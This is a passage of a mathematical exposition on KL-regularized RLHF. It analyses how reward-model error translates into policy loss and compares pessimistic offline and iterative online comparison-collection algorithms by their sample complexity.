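$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2C\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[\Delta^2]},$$

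where π_ref is the reference model, written this way to keep it apart from the start of the path. The mean squared error of the fit shrinks like 1/n, so the loss shrinks like 1/√n.

The KL identity shows how much the dropped bracket was worth. Applied to r̂ instead of r*, it gives Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π*) = β E KL(π*‖π̂). Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Delta]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Delta]=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\big].$$

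The sum on the right is the symmetrized KL divergence. For one prompt, the left side also equals A′(1) − A′(0), which is 1/β times the integral of the variance along the path, without the weight t. For small errors, this is about Var(Δ)/β, or twice the loss. Dropping the bracket therefore loosens the bound by a factor of two, but the bound is still quadratic in the error.

The next step loses the square because it bounds the averages of Δ under π̂ and π* separately. Each average is of order Δ, but the two policies are so close that the averages nearly cancel when subtracted. With an overestimate of 0.2 in the two-response example, the averages are 0.1834 and 0.1762. Their difference is 0.0072, about twice the true loss of 0.0034. Bounding them separately replaces this difference with their sum, 0.36, which is more than a hundred times the loss.

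Suppose that n comparisons give a mean squared error of v/n on the reference model's responses. For a loss of ε, the older argument requires n = 4C²v/ε². The squared bound gives a loss of at most Cv/(βn), provided C also covers the policies on the path, so it requires only n = Cv/(βε). Zhao and colleagues make the same comparison of sample sizes using the KL-ball coverage constant of Song and colleagues. In the notation used here, their bound is better when ε is well below Cβ.

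Part of the advantage comes from a careless step in the older argument and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. Bounding the average size of the error by its root-mean-square value before changing from the trained policy to the reference model makes the factor outside the square root √C instead of C. The older argument then requires 4Cv/ε² comparisons. The squared analysis still needs fewer comparisons by a factor of 4β/ε, which is 40 at β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. This advantage grows as the target loss ε shrinks and disappears when ε is about 4β.

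### The worst case for a bounded error

Suppose that |Δ(x,a)| ≤ ζ for every prompt and response. A quantity that always lies in an interval of length 2ζ has variance at most ζ², so the variance formula gives a loss of at most ζ²/(2β). The difference between two averages of Δ is at most 2ζ, so the loss is at most 2ζ as well. Together,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\min\Big\{2\zeta,\ \frac{\zeta^2}{2\beta}\Big\}.$$

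The two bounds are equal at ζ = 4β. Both hold for each prompt, so if the largest error ζ(x) varies between prompts, the loss is at most the average of min{2ζ(x), ζ(x)²/(2β)}. Prompts with ζ(x) > 4β contribute linearly and the others quadratically. Subtracting a suitable constant from the errors on each prompt can reduce ζ(x) to half the difference between the largest and smallest errors on that prompt.

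The table applies the bounds to the two-response example at β = 0.5, with only the first reward overestimated. Here ζ, half the distance between the two errors, is half the overestimate, so an overestimate of 0.2 gives ζ = 0.1.

| Overestimate | Exact loss | Var(Δ)/(2β) under π* | E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ] | ζ²/(2β) | 2ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00095 | 0.00105 | 0.0019 | 0.0025 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.0034 | 0.0042 | 0.0072 | 0.010 | 0.2 |
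| 0.4 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The loss in this example never exceeds 0.063, however large the overestimate, because an overestimate can at most make the policy always choose a response that π* already chooses 88% of the time.

The quadratic bound is tight for small errors. Take two responses that the reference model gives equally often, whose true rewards differ by 2ζ but whose estimated rewards are equal. Then π̂ splits its choices evenly, and the KL identity gives a loss of exactly

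$$\beta\log\cosh(\zeta/\beta).$$

This is close to ζ²/(2β) when ζ is small compared with β, and close to ζ − β log 2 when ζ is large. Liu uses the same function to show that the change from quadratic to linear loss affects every algorithm, not just a particular estimator.

The linear bound is also close to tight for some large errors. In the earlier example of the rare bad response, the errors ranged over an interval of length 1, so the bound 2ζ was 1, and the loss at β = 0.05 was 0.80.

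Without a KL penalty the quadratic bound is useless, since ζ²/(2β) grows without limit as β goes to zero. The policy that maximizes estimated reward then gives only the response with the highest estimate, and a tiny change in the estimates can switch it to another response. If the estimates for two responses are off by ζ in opposite directions, the policy can choose a response whose true reward is almost 2ζ lower than the other's.

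When the KL penalty β is large enough, the reference model is close to optimal without any data. It is the Gibbs policy of an estimated reward that is zero everywhere, so its reward error is −r*. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, half the gap between any two errors is at most ½, and the reference model's loss is at most 1/(8β). Liu proves a version of this bound for sequences of decisions. At β = 1, the reference model is within 0.125 of the optimum, so a guaranteed loss of at most 0.2 is worse than what it achieves without training. At β = 0.1, the bound is 1.25, which is uninformative because the reference model's loss cannot exceed 1.

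### Why the error must be at most of order β

The approximation Var(Δ)/(2β) evaluates the variance under π* only, whereas the exact formula also uses the policies between π* and π̂. To see how much they can differ, let w be the distance between the largest and smallest errors on a prompt. The ratio of π_t to π* at any response lies between e^{−tw/β} and e^{tw/β}. The variance is the smallest mean squared distance from a constant, so it too can change by no more than these factors. Putting them into the integral gives lower and upper limits on the ratio of the exact loss to the approximation:

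$$\frac{2\big(1-(1+b)e^{-b}\big)}{b^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{2\big(1+(b-1)e^{b}\big)}{b^2},\qquad b=\frac{w}{\beta}.$$

If the errors differ by at most a tenth of β, the approximation is within 7% of the exact loss. If they differ by up to β, the exact loss is between 0.53 and 2 times the approximation. If they differ by up to 10β, it is between 0.02 and about 4,000 times the approximation.

The rare-response example at β = 0.1 comes near the last two limits. The error was 1, or 10β, on one response and zero on the rest. When the reward model overestimated a bad response, π* gave that response about 7 times in a million, so the variance of the error under π* was tiny and the approximate loss was 0.000034. The exact loss was 0.12, about 3,400 times larger, because the overestimate multiplied the odds of the response by e¹⁰ and made it common under π̂. When the reward model underestimated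 a harmless response, the approximate loss was 0.005 and the exact loss was 0.0001, 50 times smaller.

Because the dependence on w/β is exponential, many of the theorems first require the estimated reward to be accurate to within about β at every response. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, use the first of their two sampling stages to meet this requirement. Every policy on the path then gives each response about as often as the policy they sample from in the second stage.

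The variance under π̂ is sometimes more convenient than the variance under π*, because a researcher can sample from π̂ but π* is unknown. Liu shows that if the errors differ by at most β, the loss is at most 0.72 Var(Δ)/β, with the variance taken under π̂. In the two-response example with an overestimate of 0.2, this bound is 0.0044 and the exact loss is 0.0034. If the errors differ by 10β, the same argument gives a constant of 220 instead of 0.72, so the bound is of little use.

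### When the optimizer is not exact

The calculations so far assume that training finds π̂ exactly, which PPO does not. The KL identity extends them to a trained policy π that only comes close. Let o = Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π) be the shortfall of π on the estimated objective, which the identity equates to β times the average KL divergence of π from π̂. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=o+\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Delta]\big).$$

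The last bracket is the only interaction between the two kinds of error. Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference between averages under two policies by the square root of their KL divergence. If |Δ| ≤ ζ, it gives a limit of 2√(o·s) on that bracket, with s = ζ²/(2β), so that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le\big(\sqrt{o}+\sqrt{s}\big)^2 .$$

If the reward error alone causes a loss of at most 0.01 and the optimization shortfall is 0.01, the total loss can therefore reach 0.04 but not exceed it. The loss still scales with the square of the reward error, provided o is also small. If a training run stops at a fixed distance from π̂, more comparisons reduce s but leave o unchanged, and the measured loss levels off.

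### The linear case

For linear rewards the error is Δ(x,a) = ⟨e, φ(x,a)⟩ with e = θ̂ − θ*. Let Σ* be the covariance matrix of the features under π*, computed separately for each prompt around that prompt's mean and then averaged over prompts. The variance of Δ under π* is eᵀΣ*e, so for small errors

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\approx\frac{\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma^*}^2}{2\beta}.$$

To this order, an error in θ causes no loss if it lies along a direction in which the features of π*'s responses do not vary. Replacing Σ* in the variance formula with the corresponding covariance under π_t and integrating over t gives the exact loss.

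How many comparisons does a small loss take? The following estimate is a large-sample calculation derived here, not a theorem from one of the papers. Suppose that labellers compare n pairs and that both responses in each pair are independent draws from π*. The average of zzᵀ over such pairs, with z the feature difference, is 2Σ*. Each comparison provides information about θ equal to zzᵀ times the slope of the logistic function at that pair's reward difference, and the slope is at least γ. For large n, the covariance matrix of the maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore at most (2γnΣ*)⁻¹. The expected value of eᵀΣ*e is then at most d/(2γn), since Σ* multiplied by its inverse is the identity matrix, whose trace is d. Dividing by 2β,

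$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\big]\lesssim\frac{d}{4\beta\gamma n}.$$

With d = 100, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, this is 1,250/n, so 125,000 comparisons are enough for a loss of 0.01 and 1.25 million for a loss of 0.001. At 125,000 comparisons, the root-mean-square reward error under π* is about 0.045, or 0.45β. Under the older argument, which bounds the two averages of Δ separately, a loss of 0.01 requires 10 million comparisons even with this ideal source of data, and a loss of 0.001 requires a billion.

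The finite-sample bound on the in-sample error gives a slightly worse figure. The average of ‖e‖²_Σ is at most d/γ², and Σ is about 2nΣ* here, so the loss is at most about d/(4βγ²n), or 6,250/n. The extra factor of 1/γ appears because the finite-sample argument uses the most label noise and the least curvature at every pair. In the large-sample calculation, both equal the slope of the logistic function at that pair, so one factor of the slope cancels.

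Liu proves a limit of the same form for a problem in which the rewards are known and a learner estimates how its actions change the state of its environment. With N samples per state-action pair, the expected loss approaches tr(WΣ_Q)/(2βN). Σ_Q is the covariance of the estimated long-run values of the actions, and W weights it by how much the optimal policy varies its choices, as Σ* does above. In simulations with a million samples per pair, the measured loss on seven test problems agreed with the formula to within 2.1%, although the constants ranged over four orders of magnitude. This is good evidence for the variance formula, but the simulations involved no human comparisons or logistic fit, so they do not test the factor 1/(4γ).

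Nobody can draw pairs from π* before knowing the reward. If both responses come from the reference model instead, the same calculation gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\big]\lesssim\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^*\Sigma_0^{-1})}{4\beta\gamma n}.$$

The trace replaces d, and it is at most the single-policy measure D²_{π*}. In the earlier two-feature example, where only citation matters and the reference model cites a source in one response out of 400, the trace is 80, while d = 2. With 200,000 comparisons, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.197, the estimated loss is at most 0.005 for pairs from the reference model and 0.00013 for pairs from π*. The standard error of the citation weight is then about 0.06, which is below β. With 20,000 comparisons it is 0.2, or 2β, and the approximation is no longer reliable.

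## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

The large-sample estimates above assume that the reward error is small compared with β on the responses that matter. In offline learning, the researcher cannot collect more labels, so this assumption may not hold.

### Overestimated rewards attract the policy

For any fixed policy π that we want to compete with, the calculation from the previous section gives

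$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Delta]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\hat\pi).$$

Positive and negative reward errors tend to cancel in the average under π, because the labels do not influence π. They tend to cancel less under π̂, which depends on the labels and gives a response more weight the more the fit overestimates its reward.

Suppose the reference model gives a thousand unrelated responses with equal probability, all with the same true reward, and the reward model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average error is close to zero over the reference model's responses, but at β = 0.1 it is nearly 0.4 over π̂'s responses. The best policy here is the reference model itself, and the penalized loss of π̂ is nearly 0.2.

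Xiong and colleagues point out that this also makes the average over π̂ hard to bound. The error and the policy depend on the same labels, so the usual arguments about averages over a fixed distribution do not apply. Requiring accurate rewards under every policy that training might produce amounts to all-policy coverage, which is rarely realistic for language models. Pessimism avoids this requirement. If the researcher lowers the estimated reward until Δ ≤ 0 at every response, the average over π̂ cannot be positive, whatever π̂ is. Only the average over π remains to be bounded, which requires coverage of that policy alone.

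### Subtracting the uncertainty

Xiong and colleagues call their offline algorithm Offline GSHF, for Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback. It fits θ̂ by maximum likelihood, subtracts κ times the uncertainty from the estimated reward, and optimizes the result with the KL penalty. The multiplier κ is the earlier bound on the in-sample error, of order √(d + log(1/δ))/γ, so ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ κ with probability at least 1 − δ. They measure uncertainty relative to a fixed reference vector ν, typically the average feature vector of the reference model's responses.

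The subtraction comes in two versions. Write φ(x,π) for the average feature vector of π's responses to x. The averaged version puts the expectation inside the norm and chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\langle\hat\theta,\phi(x,\pi)\rangle-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\big]-\kappa\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_x\phi(x,\pi)-\nu\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The pointwise version lowers the reward of each response separately and returns the Gibbs policy of

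$$\hat r(x,a)=\langle\hat\theta,\phi(x,a)\rangle-\kappa\,\|\phi(x,a)-\nu\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

For a vector v, κ‖v‖_{Σ⁻¹} is the largest amount by which ⟨θ̂,v⟩ can exceed ⟨θ,v⟩ when ‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ ≤ κ. The averaged version therefore maximizes the worst case over all parameters that are plausible given the data. The pointwise version is more cautious because it uses a separate worst-case parameter for each response, even if no single parameter is the worst case for all of them.

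Theorem 1 of Xiong and colleagues holds for every comparison policy π in their class, with probability at least 1 − δ. For the averaged version,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2\kappa\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_x\phi(x,\pi)-\nu\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

and for the pointwise version,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,a\sim\pi}\|\phi(x,a)-\nu\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\hat\pi).$$

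Setting π = π* gives a bound on the penalized loss. Apart from the KL term, the averaged version has the smaller bound, because the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms.

The proof for the averaged version is short. Let v(π) be the vector inside the norm, and let L(π) be the quantity that the algorithm maximizes, minus the constant ⟨θ̂,ν⟩. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the estimate ⟨θ̂,v(π)⟩ is within κ‖v(π)‖_{Σ⁻¹} of its true value for all policies at once, including π̂. Hence

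$$L(\pi)\le J(\pi)-\langle\theta^*,\nu\rangle\le L(\pi)+2\kappa\|v(\pi)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

Since π̂ maximizes L, we have J(π̂) − ⟨θ*,ν⟩ ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π), and applying the right-hand inequality to π finishes the argument. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound holds for every policy simultaneously, so it applies to π̂ even though π̂ depends on the labels.

### What the reference vector does

Comparisons give information only about differences between responses, and subtracting ν turns the features into differences. In the earlier example, one prompt has two responses with features (1,1) and (1,0). Comparing them gives no information about the first feature, so without ν the uncertainty of either response would stay above 1/√λ regardless of the number of comparisons. If the reference model gives the two responses equally often, ν is (1,½). The differences from ν are then (0,±½), and their uncertainty shrinks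 like 1/√n.

The pointwise version can fail when it uses a single ν for all prompts. If some feature depends only on the prompt, φ(x,a) − ν keeps that feature, and comparisons cannot reduce the uncertainty about it. Replacing ν with the reference model's average features for each prompt fixes this. The same proof works because the change shifts all estimated rewards for a prompt by the same amount.

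In the averaged version, suppose the reference vector ν is the reference model's average feature vector. Then v(π₀) = 0, and setting π = π₀ in the theorem gives J(π̂) ≥ J(π₀). So with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy does at least as well as the reference model on the penalized objective, however poor the coverage. Its true reward is also at least as high, since the KL penalty is zero for π₀ and nonnegative for π̂.

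The earlier example with length and citations shows that the pointwise version has no such guarantee. With the same 20,000 comparisons, suppose the true citation weight is 0.5, the fit is exact, κ = 7.2 and β = 0.1. The uncertainty of the citation feature is 0.1, and the optimal policy cites a source 27% of the time.

- The averaged version keeps the citation rate at 0.25%, because raising it costs 0.72 per unit in uncertainty and earns only 0.5 in estimated reward. Its loss is 0.030, the same as the reference model's, while the theorem's bound is 0.39.
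- The pointwise version lowers the reward of a response with a citation by 0.68 more than that of a response without one. The citation rate drops to 0.04%, and the policy is slightly worse than the reference model.

With the same κ and an exact fit, the averaged version starts to raise the citation rate only after about 41,500 comparisons. If the true weight had been zero and the estimate 0.2, the same caution would have prevented a harmful change. Pessimism gives the same result in both cases because the data are equally limited.

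### From the bound to a sample size

Let v be the difference between the average features of π* and ν. Under the single-policy condition of Xiong and colleagues, with its constant c, the uncertainty of v is at most 1/√(cn), so the loss is at most 2κ/√(cn). It falls to ε once

$$n=\frac{4\kappa^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2},\qquad\text{which is of order}\quad\frac{d}{c\,\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

In one ideal case, where every comparison is between a response from π* and one from the reference model, c is at least 1. Even then, the formula requires about 100 million comparisons when d = 100, γ = 0.197, κ² = d/γ² and ε = 0.01.

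The appendix to Xiong and colleagues' paper gives a weaker bound on the uncertainty, √(d/(cn)), which would require on the order of d²/ε² comparisons. Their proof sums d eigenvalues of vvᵀ as if all of them could be positive, but vvᵀ has rank one, so only one can be. Correcting this gives the d/ε² that Zhao, Ji and colleagues attribute to Xiong and colleagues.

Better data cannot improve the 1/ε² in this bound. Feature differences have length at most 2, so no eigenvalue of Σ exceeds λ + 4n, and the uncertainty of v is at least ‖v‖/√(λ + 4n) for any dataset. Zhao, Ji and colleagues make the same point and attribute the slow rate to the proof, which cancels the KL terms and does not use their curvature.

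### Pessimism inside DPO

The pointwise version is easy to use with existing training methods, since a researcher can run PPO on the lowered reward and change nothing else. The averaged penalty depends on the whole policy across all prompts, so it does not reduce to a fixed score for each response.

Xiong and colleagues also derive a pessimistic form of DPO. Let Γ(x,a) be the amount subtracted from the reward. If π is the Gibbs policy of r − Γ, then r equals Γ + β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives the objective

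$$\sum\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^w|x)}{\pi_0(a^w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^l|x)}{\pi_0(a^l|x)}+\Gamma(x,a^w)-\Gamma(x,a^l)\Big),$$

where aʷ is the response that the labeller preferred and aˡ the other one. Training should maximize this sum; the proposition as printed calls it a loss to minimize, but the appendix has the sign right.

The added terms act as a margin for each pair. Suppose the comparisons imply a reward difference of 1 and the preferred response is more uncertain by 0.4. The policy then only has to account for a difference of 0.6, and at β = 0.1 it multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 400 instead of 22,000.

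### Why underestimates make the fast rate possible

In work first posted in February 2025, Zhao, Ji and colleagues kept the subtraction and changed the analysis. Their algorithm, KL-PCB, addresses the simpler problem in which the learner observes a noisy reward for each response instead of a comparison. The data come from the reference model. KL-PCB fits a reward ḡ by least squares, subtracts Γ(x,a) = ω_n·D(x,a), and returns the Gibbs policy of the result. Here D(x,a) is the square root of the coverage measure D²(x,a), in a form without the prompt-dependent shift, and

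$$\omega_n^2=\frac{128\,\log(2N/\delta)}{3n}+18\,\epsilon_c ,$$

where N is the covering number at scale ε_c, which they set to order 1/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, ḡ is within Γ of the true reward everywhere, so the lowered estimate satisfies −2Γ ≤ Δ ≤ 0.

Their proof begins with the earlier mean-value bound, which averages the squared error under an unknown policy on the path from π* to π̂. Without pessimism, one has to cover every policy on that path. Zhao, Ji and colleagues show that, when Δ ≤ 0, π* is the worst case. Let G(t) be the mean of Δ² under the path policy π_t, where t = 0 gives π* and t = 1 gives π̂. Because π_t is proportional to π* times e^{tΔ/β}, differentiating gives

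$$G'(t)=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi_t}\big(\Delta^2,\Delta\big).$$

If Δ is never positive, Δ² is largest where Δ is lowest, so the covariance is zero or negative. G therefore never increases along the path, and its maximum is at π*. This is because the policy shifts probability away from the responses whose rewards are most underestimated, which are the ones with the largest errors.

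In the example of the rare response at β = 0.1, the mean squared error can rise or fall along the path from π* to π̂. It rose from 0.000007 to 0.13 when the reward model overestimated the bad response's reward by 1, and fell from 0.001 to 0.00000005 when the model underestimated a harmless response's reward by 1.

Putting G(t) ≤ G(0) into the exact variance formula gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Delta^2]\le\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Gamma^2]=\frac{2\,\omega_n^2}{\beta}\,D^2_{\pi^*}.$$

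Zhao, Ji and colleagues start from the mean-value bound, so their constant is twice as large. Since ω_n² shrinks like log N/n, the loss is at most ε once

$$n=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{D^2_{\pi^*}\,\log N}{\beta\,\varepsilon}\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The theorem requires ε to be sufficiently small.

The constants are too large to be practical. For a linear class with d = 100, B = 1 and a million observations, ω_n is about 0.25. A typical response from the reference model has D of about 10, so the algorithm subtracts about 2.5 from rewards that lie between 0 and 1. Reducing this typical subtraction to 0.1 would take about 900 million observations. Subtracting the same amount from every response to a prompt would not change the Gibbs policy, but the subtraction varies with coverage.

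Zhao, Ji and colleagues also ran simulations with observed rewards. In two-armed problems, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. In a linear problem with 20 features and 100 responses, there was a steady gap in loss between three data-collecting policies with different coverage. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, two data-collecting policies differed in loss at small sample sizes, but the gap vanished as the sample grew. The researchers interpret the MNIST result as agreeing with the theory, though the gap should persist if a coverage factor multiplies the loss.

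### From observed rewards to comparisons

An appendix by Zhao, Ji and colleagues extends the method to comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. Maximum likelihood replaces least squares, and D² takes the form defined earlier, which ignores shifts that depend only on the prompt. The lowered estimate lies below the true reward plus such a shift, which is enough because the shift changes neither the Gibbs policy nor the loss. The sample size in their theorem is of order 1/(βε) times the smaller of D²_{π*} and C^{π*}, where C^{π*} is the largest probability ratio between π* and the reference model.

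Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, which hides the effect of the reward range. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, make it explicit. For rewards between 0 and B, they bound the loss by a constant times

$$\frac{D^2_{\pi^*}}{\beta}\cdot\frac{e^{B}}{(2\alpha-1)^2}\cdot\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n},$$

plus a small discretization term. Here α is the probability that the learner receives the labeller's true choice instead of its opposite. Their interest is privacy, so a randomizer flips some labels on purpose, and the likelihood takes the flips into account. Ordinary RLHF is the case α = 1. At a privacy parameter of 1, the randomizer flips 27% of the labels, and the same guarantee takes 4.7 times as many comparisons. The factor e^B is again milder than the 1/γ² in κ²: at B = 5 it is 148, against about 22,600.

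For linear rewards, one can also apply the covariance argument directly to the pointwise version of Offline GSHF, with a reference vector for each prompt. The following calculation combines the two papers' arguments. The lowered reward satisfies Δ ≤ 0 up to a prompt-dependent shift, and the error is at most twice the subtraction. If all pairs come from the reference model, the squared uncertainty of a response is about D²(x,a)/(2n), so

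$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{\kappa^2\,D^2_{\pi^*}}{\beta\,n}.$$

The algorithm of Xiong and colleagues thus already had the fast rate in its pointwise version, and only the analysis was missing.

### Three analyses compared

The third offline bound comes from Zhao, Ye and colleagues, who use the plain estimate without pessimism. They designed a two-stage method for collecting data, and Zhao, Ji and colleagues get an offline result from it by dropping the second stage. The table omits constants, logarithms and the slope constant.

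| Analysis | Pessimism | Coverage | Comparisons for loss ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | yes | single-policy | d/ε² |
| Zhao, Ye and colleagues | no | all-policy | D² log N/(βε) |
| Zhao, Ji and colleagues | yes | single-policy | D²_{π*} log N/(βε) |

Single-policy coverage reduces the sample size by an amount that depends on what people want. In the length and citation example, it cuts the sample size by a factor of 200 if they care only about length, but by a factor of less than 4 if they care only about citations.

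The fast rate does not always give the smaller sample size. The entry d/ε² omits the coverage constant of Xiong and colleagues, which can be much better than D²_{π*}. Let q = vᵀΣ₀⁻¹v, the squared shift in average features between the reference model and π*, measured in standard deviations. With linear rewards and pairs from the reference model, the averaged version needs 2κ²q/ε² comparisons and the calculation above needs κ²D²_{π*}/(βε). The latter is smaller only if

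$$\varepsilon<\frac{2\beta q}{D^2_{\pi^*}} .$$

When citations matter, q is 29 and the threshold is 0.053. For a loss of 0.01, the fast bound requires 5.6 million comparisons and the slow one 30 million. For a loss of 0.001, they require 56 million and 3 billion. But if there are 1,280 features and π* differs from the reference model by one standard deviation in a single direction, then q = 1 and D²_{π*} is about 1,280, so at β = 0.1 the fast bound is better only for losses below 0.00016. This is because the fast bound depends on the uncertainty in all 1,280 directions, while the averaged version depends only on the uncertainty in the direction where π* differs.

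Pessimism can also cause a larger loss than it prevents. With 200,000 comparisons in the citation example, the plain fit loses at most 0.005 by the earlier large-sample estimate. The pointwise version with κ = 7.2 still lowers the reward of a citation by about 0.22. Even if θ̂ is exactly right, the policy then cites a source in 4% of its responses instead of 27%, and loses about 0.02. The theory sets κ to protect against the worst plausible dataset, and a smaller multiplier would do better on a typical one.

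### Uncertainty for neural reward models

Uncertainty takes little compute when the reward is linear. With d = 1,280, Σ has about 1.6 million entries and needs inverting only once. The uncertainty of each new response then takes one matrix–vector product to compute. Zhao, Ji and colleagues note that if every prompt-response pair has its own feature, counting how often each pair appears is enough to estimate D²(x,a).

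There is no such formula for a reward model whose layers are all trained, because D² is then a supremum over pairs of neural networks. Applying the linear formula to the last layer ignores any error in the features. Zhao, Ji and colleagues say that heuristics can approximate D² efficiently, whereas Xiong and colleagues call uncertainty estimation for neural networks an open problem. The theorems require a subtraction that, with high probability, is large enough at every response, so they do not cover the heuristics.

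The best-known substitute is an ensemble. Xiong and colleagues describe a method by Coste and co-authors from 2023, who trained five reward models r₁,…,r₅ independently and lowered the average score by a multiple μ of the variance:

$$\hat r(x,a)=\bar r(x,a)-\mu\cdot\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(r_i(x,a)-\bar r(x,a)\big)^2,\qquad \bar r=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^5 r_i .$$

Xiong and colleagues report that this significantly reduced over-optimization, in which the estimated reward keeps rising while the true reward does not. This held for both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

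The ensemble penalty differs from the theoretical one in two ways. It is a variance, so doubling the disagreement among the models quadruples it, whereas Γ behaves like a standard deviation. It also measures how much the five models disagree, rather than how far they are from the truth. If all five overestimate the reward of an unfamiliar kind of response by the same amount, the penalty is zero and does not correct the overestimate.

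In the linear case, where the features are fixed, the likelihood has a single maximum whenever the comparisons give any information about every direction. Five models fitted to the same data then agree exactly, so the penalty is zero even in directions that the data barely cover. Fitting each model to a different random resample of the comparisons would restore some disagreement. Neural networks disagree even on identical data, because they start from different random weights and process the comparisons in a different order, but the size of that disagreement has no guaranteed relation to κ‖φ(x,a) − ν‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

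## Collecting comparisons in rounds, with or without an offline dataset

A researcher who can still ask for labels does not have to penalize every unfamiliar response, because they can sample such responses and have people compare them. According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic and Meta repeated RLHF about once a week, each time collecting comparisons of the newest model's answers. For Llama 2, Meta started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and added 1.4 million during training. The theoretical question is which responses the labellers should compare in each round.

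### A main policy and a second policy

Online Iterative GSHF, the algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, runs for T rounds and collects m comparisons in each. A round has four steps:

1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood to all the comparisons collected so far.
2. Take the Gibbs policy of the fitted reward as the main policy π¹, without any pessimism or optimism.
3. Choose a second policy π².
4. For each of m prompts, draw one response from π¹ and one from π², and ask a labeller which is better.

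Only the main policy is a candidate for the final model. The second policy is used to make the comparisons informative, so it doesn't matter much if its responses are poor.

There are two ways to choose π². If an offline dataset already covers the relevant responses, the researcher can simply use a fixed policy, normally the reference model. Otherwise, π² should be the policy whose responses are most uncertain relative to those of π¹. Σ, φ(x,π) and κ mean the same as in the offline algorithm, but Σ now includes all the comparisons so far and κ is of order √(d log(T/δ))/γ. For the prompts x₁,…,x_m of the round, define

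$$U(\pi)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big\|\phi(x_i,\pi)-\phi(x_i,\pi^1)\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} .$$

The second policy maximizes U(π) among the policies that satisfy

$$\frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x_i)\,\|\,\pi^1(\cdot|x_i)\big)\le\kappa\,U(\pi).$$

Without this KL budget, the most uncertain policy might produce strange text that no good model would write, and labels on such text would be wasted. The budget excludes policies that the data already show to be worse than π¹, but it never excludes π*. To see this, fix a prompt. The optimal policy does at least as well as π¹ on the penalized objective, and π¹ is the Gibbs policy of the fitted reward, so

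$$0\le\langle\theta^*-\hat\theta,\ \phi(x,\pi^*)-\phi(x,\pi^1)\rangle-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi^1).$$

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the first term is at most κ‖φ(x,π*) − φ(x,π¹)‖_{Σ⁻¹}. Averaging over the prompts gives the budget condition for π*. As comparisons accumulate, U shrinks and the budget tightens, which pulls the second policy towards the main one. The budget also ensures that, up to sampling error over prompts, the penalized objective of π² is at most 2κU(π²) below that of π¹. This is useful if the people who label the responses are also users.

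### Why some round must be good

The right-hand side of the last inequality is the loss of π¹ on that prompt, so the main policy's average loss over prompts is at most κU(π*). Since π* is within the budget and π² maximizes U within it, the average loss is also at most κU(π²), apart from sampling error over prompts.

So the uncertainty of the pair that labellers are about to compare limits the current loss. If that uncertainty is small, the main policy is already good. If it is large, the m new comparisons will reduce it, and by the elliptical potential lemma this can't happen in many rounds. Write U_t for the value of U(π²) in round t. For batches of m comparisons the lemma takes the form

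$$\sum_{t=1}^T\log\big(1+mU_t^2\big)\le d\,\log\Big(1+\frac{4mT}{d\lambda}\Big).$$

At least one round is no worse than the average, so once T exceeds d times the logarithm on the right, some round has mU_t² ≤ e − 1. The loss in that round is at most about 1.3κ/√m, and setting this bound equal to ε gives a batch size m of order d/(γ²ε²).

Theorem 3 of Xiong and colleagues is the result of this argument. With batches of m = d/(γ²ε²) and about d log d rounds, there is, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, a round whose main policy has penalized loss of order ε. The total number of comparisons is

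$$mT=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

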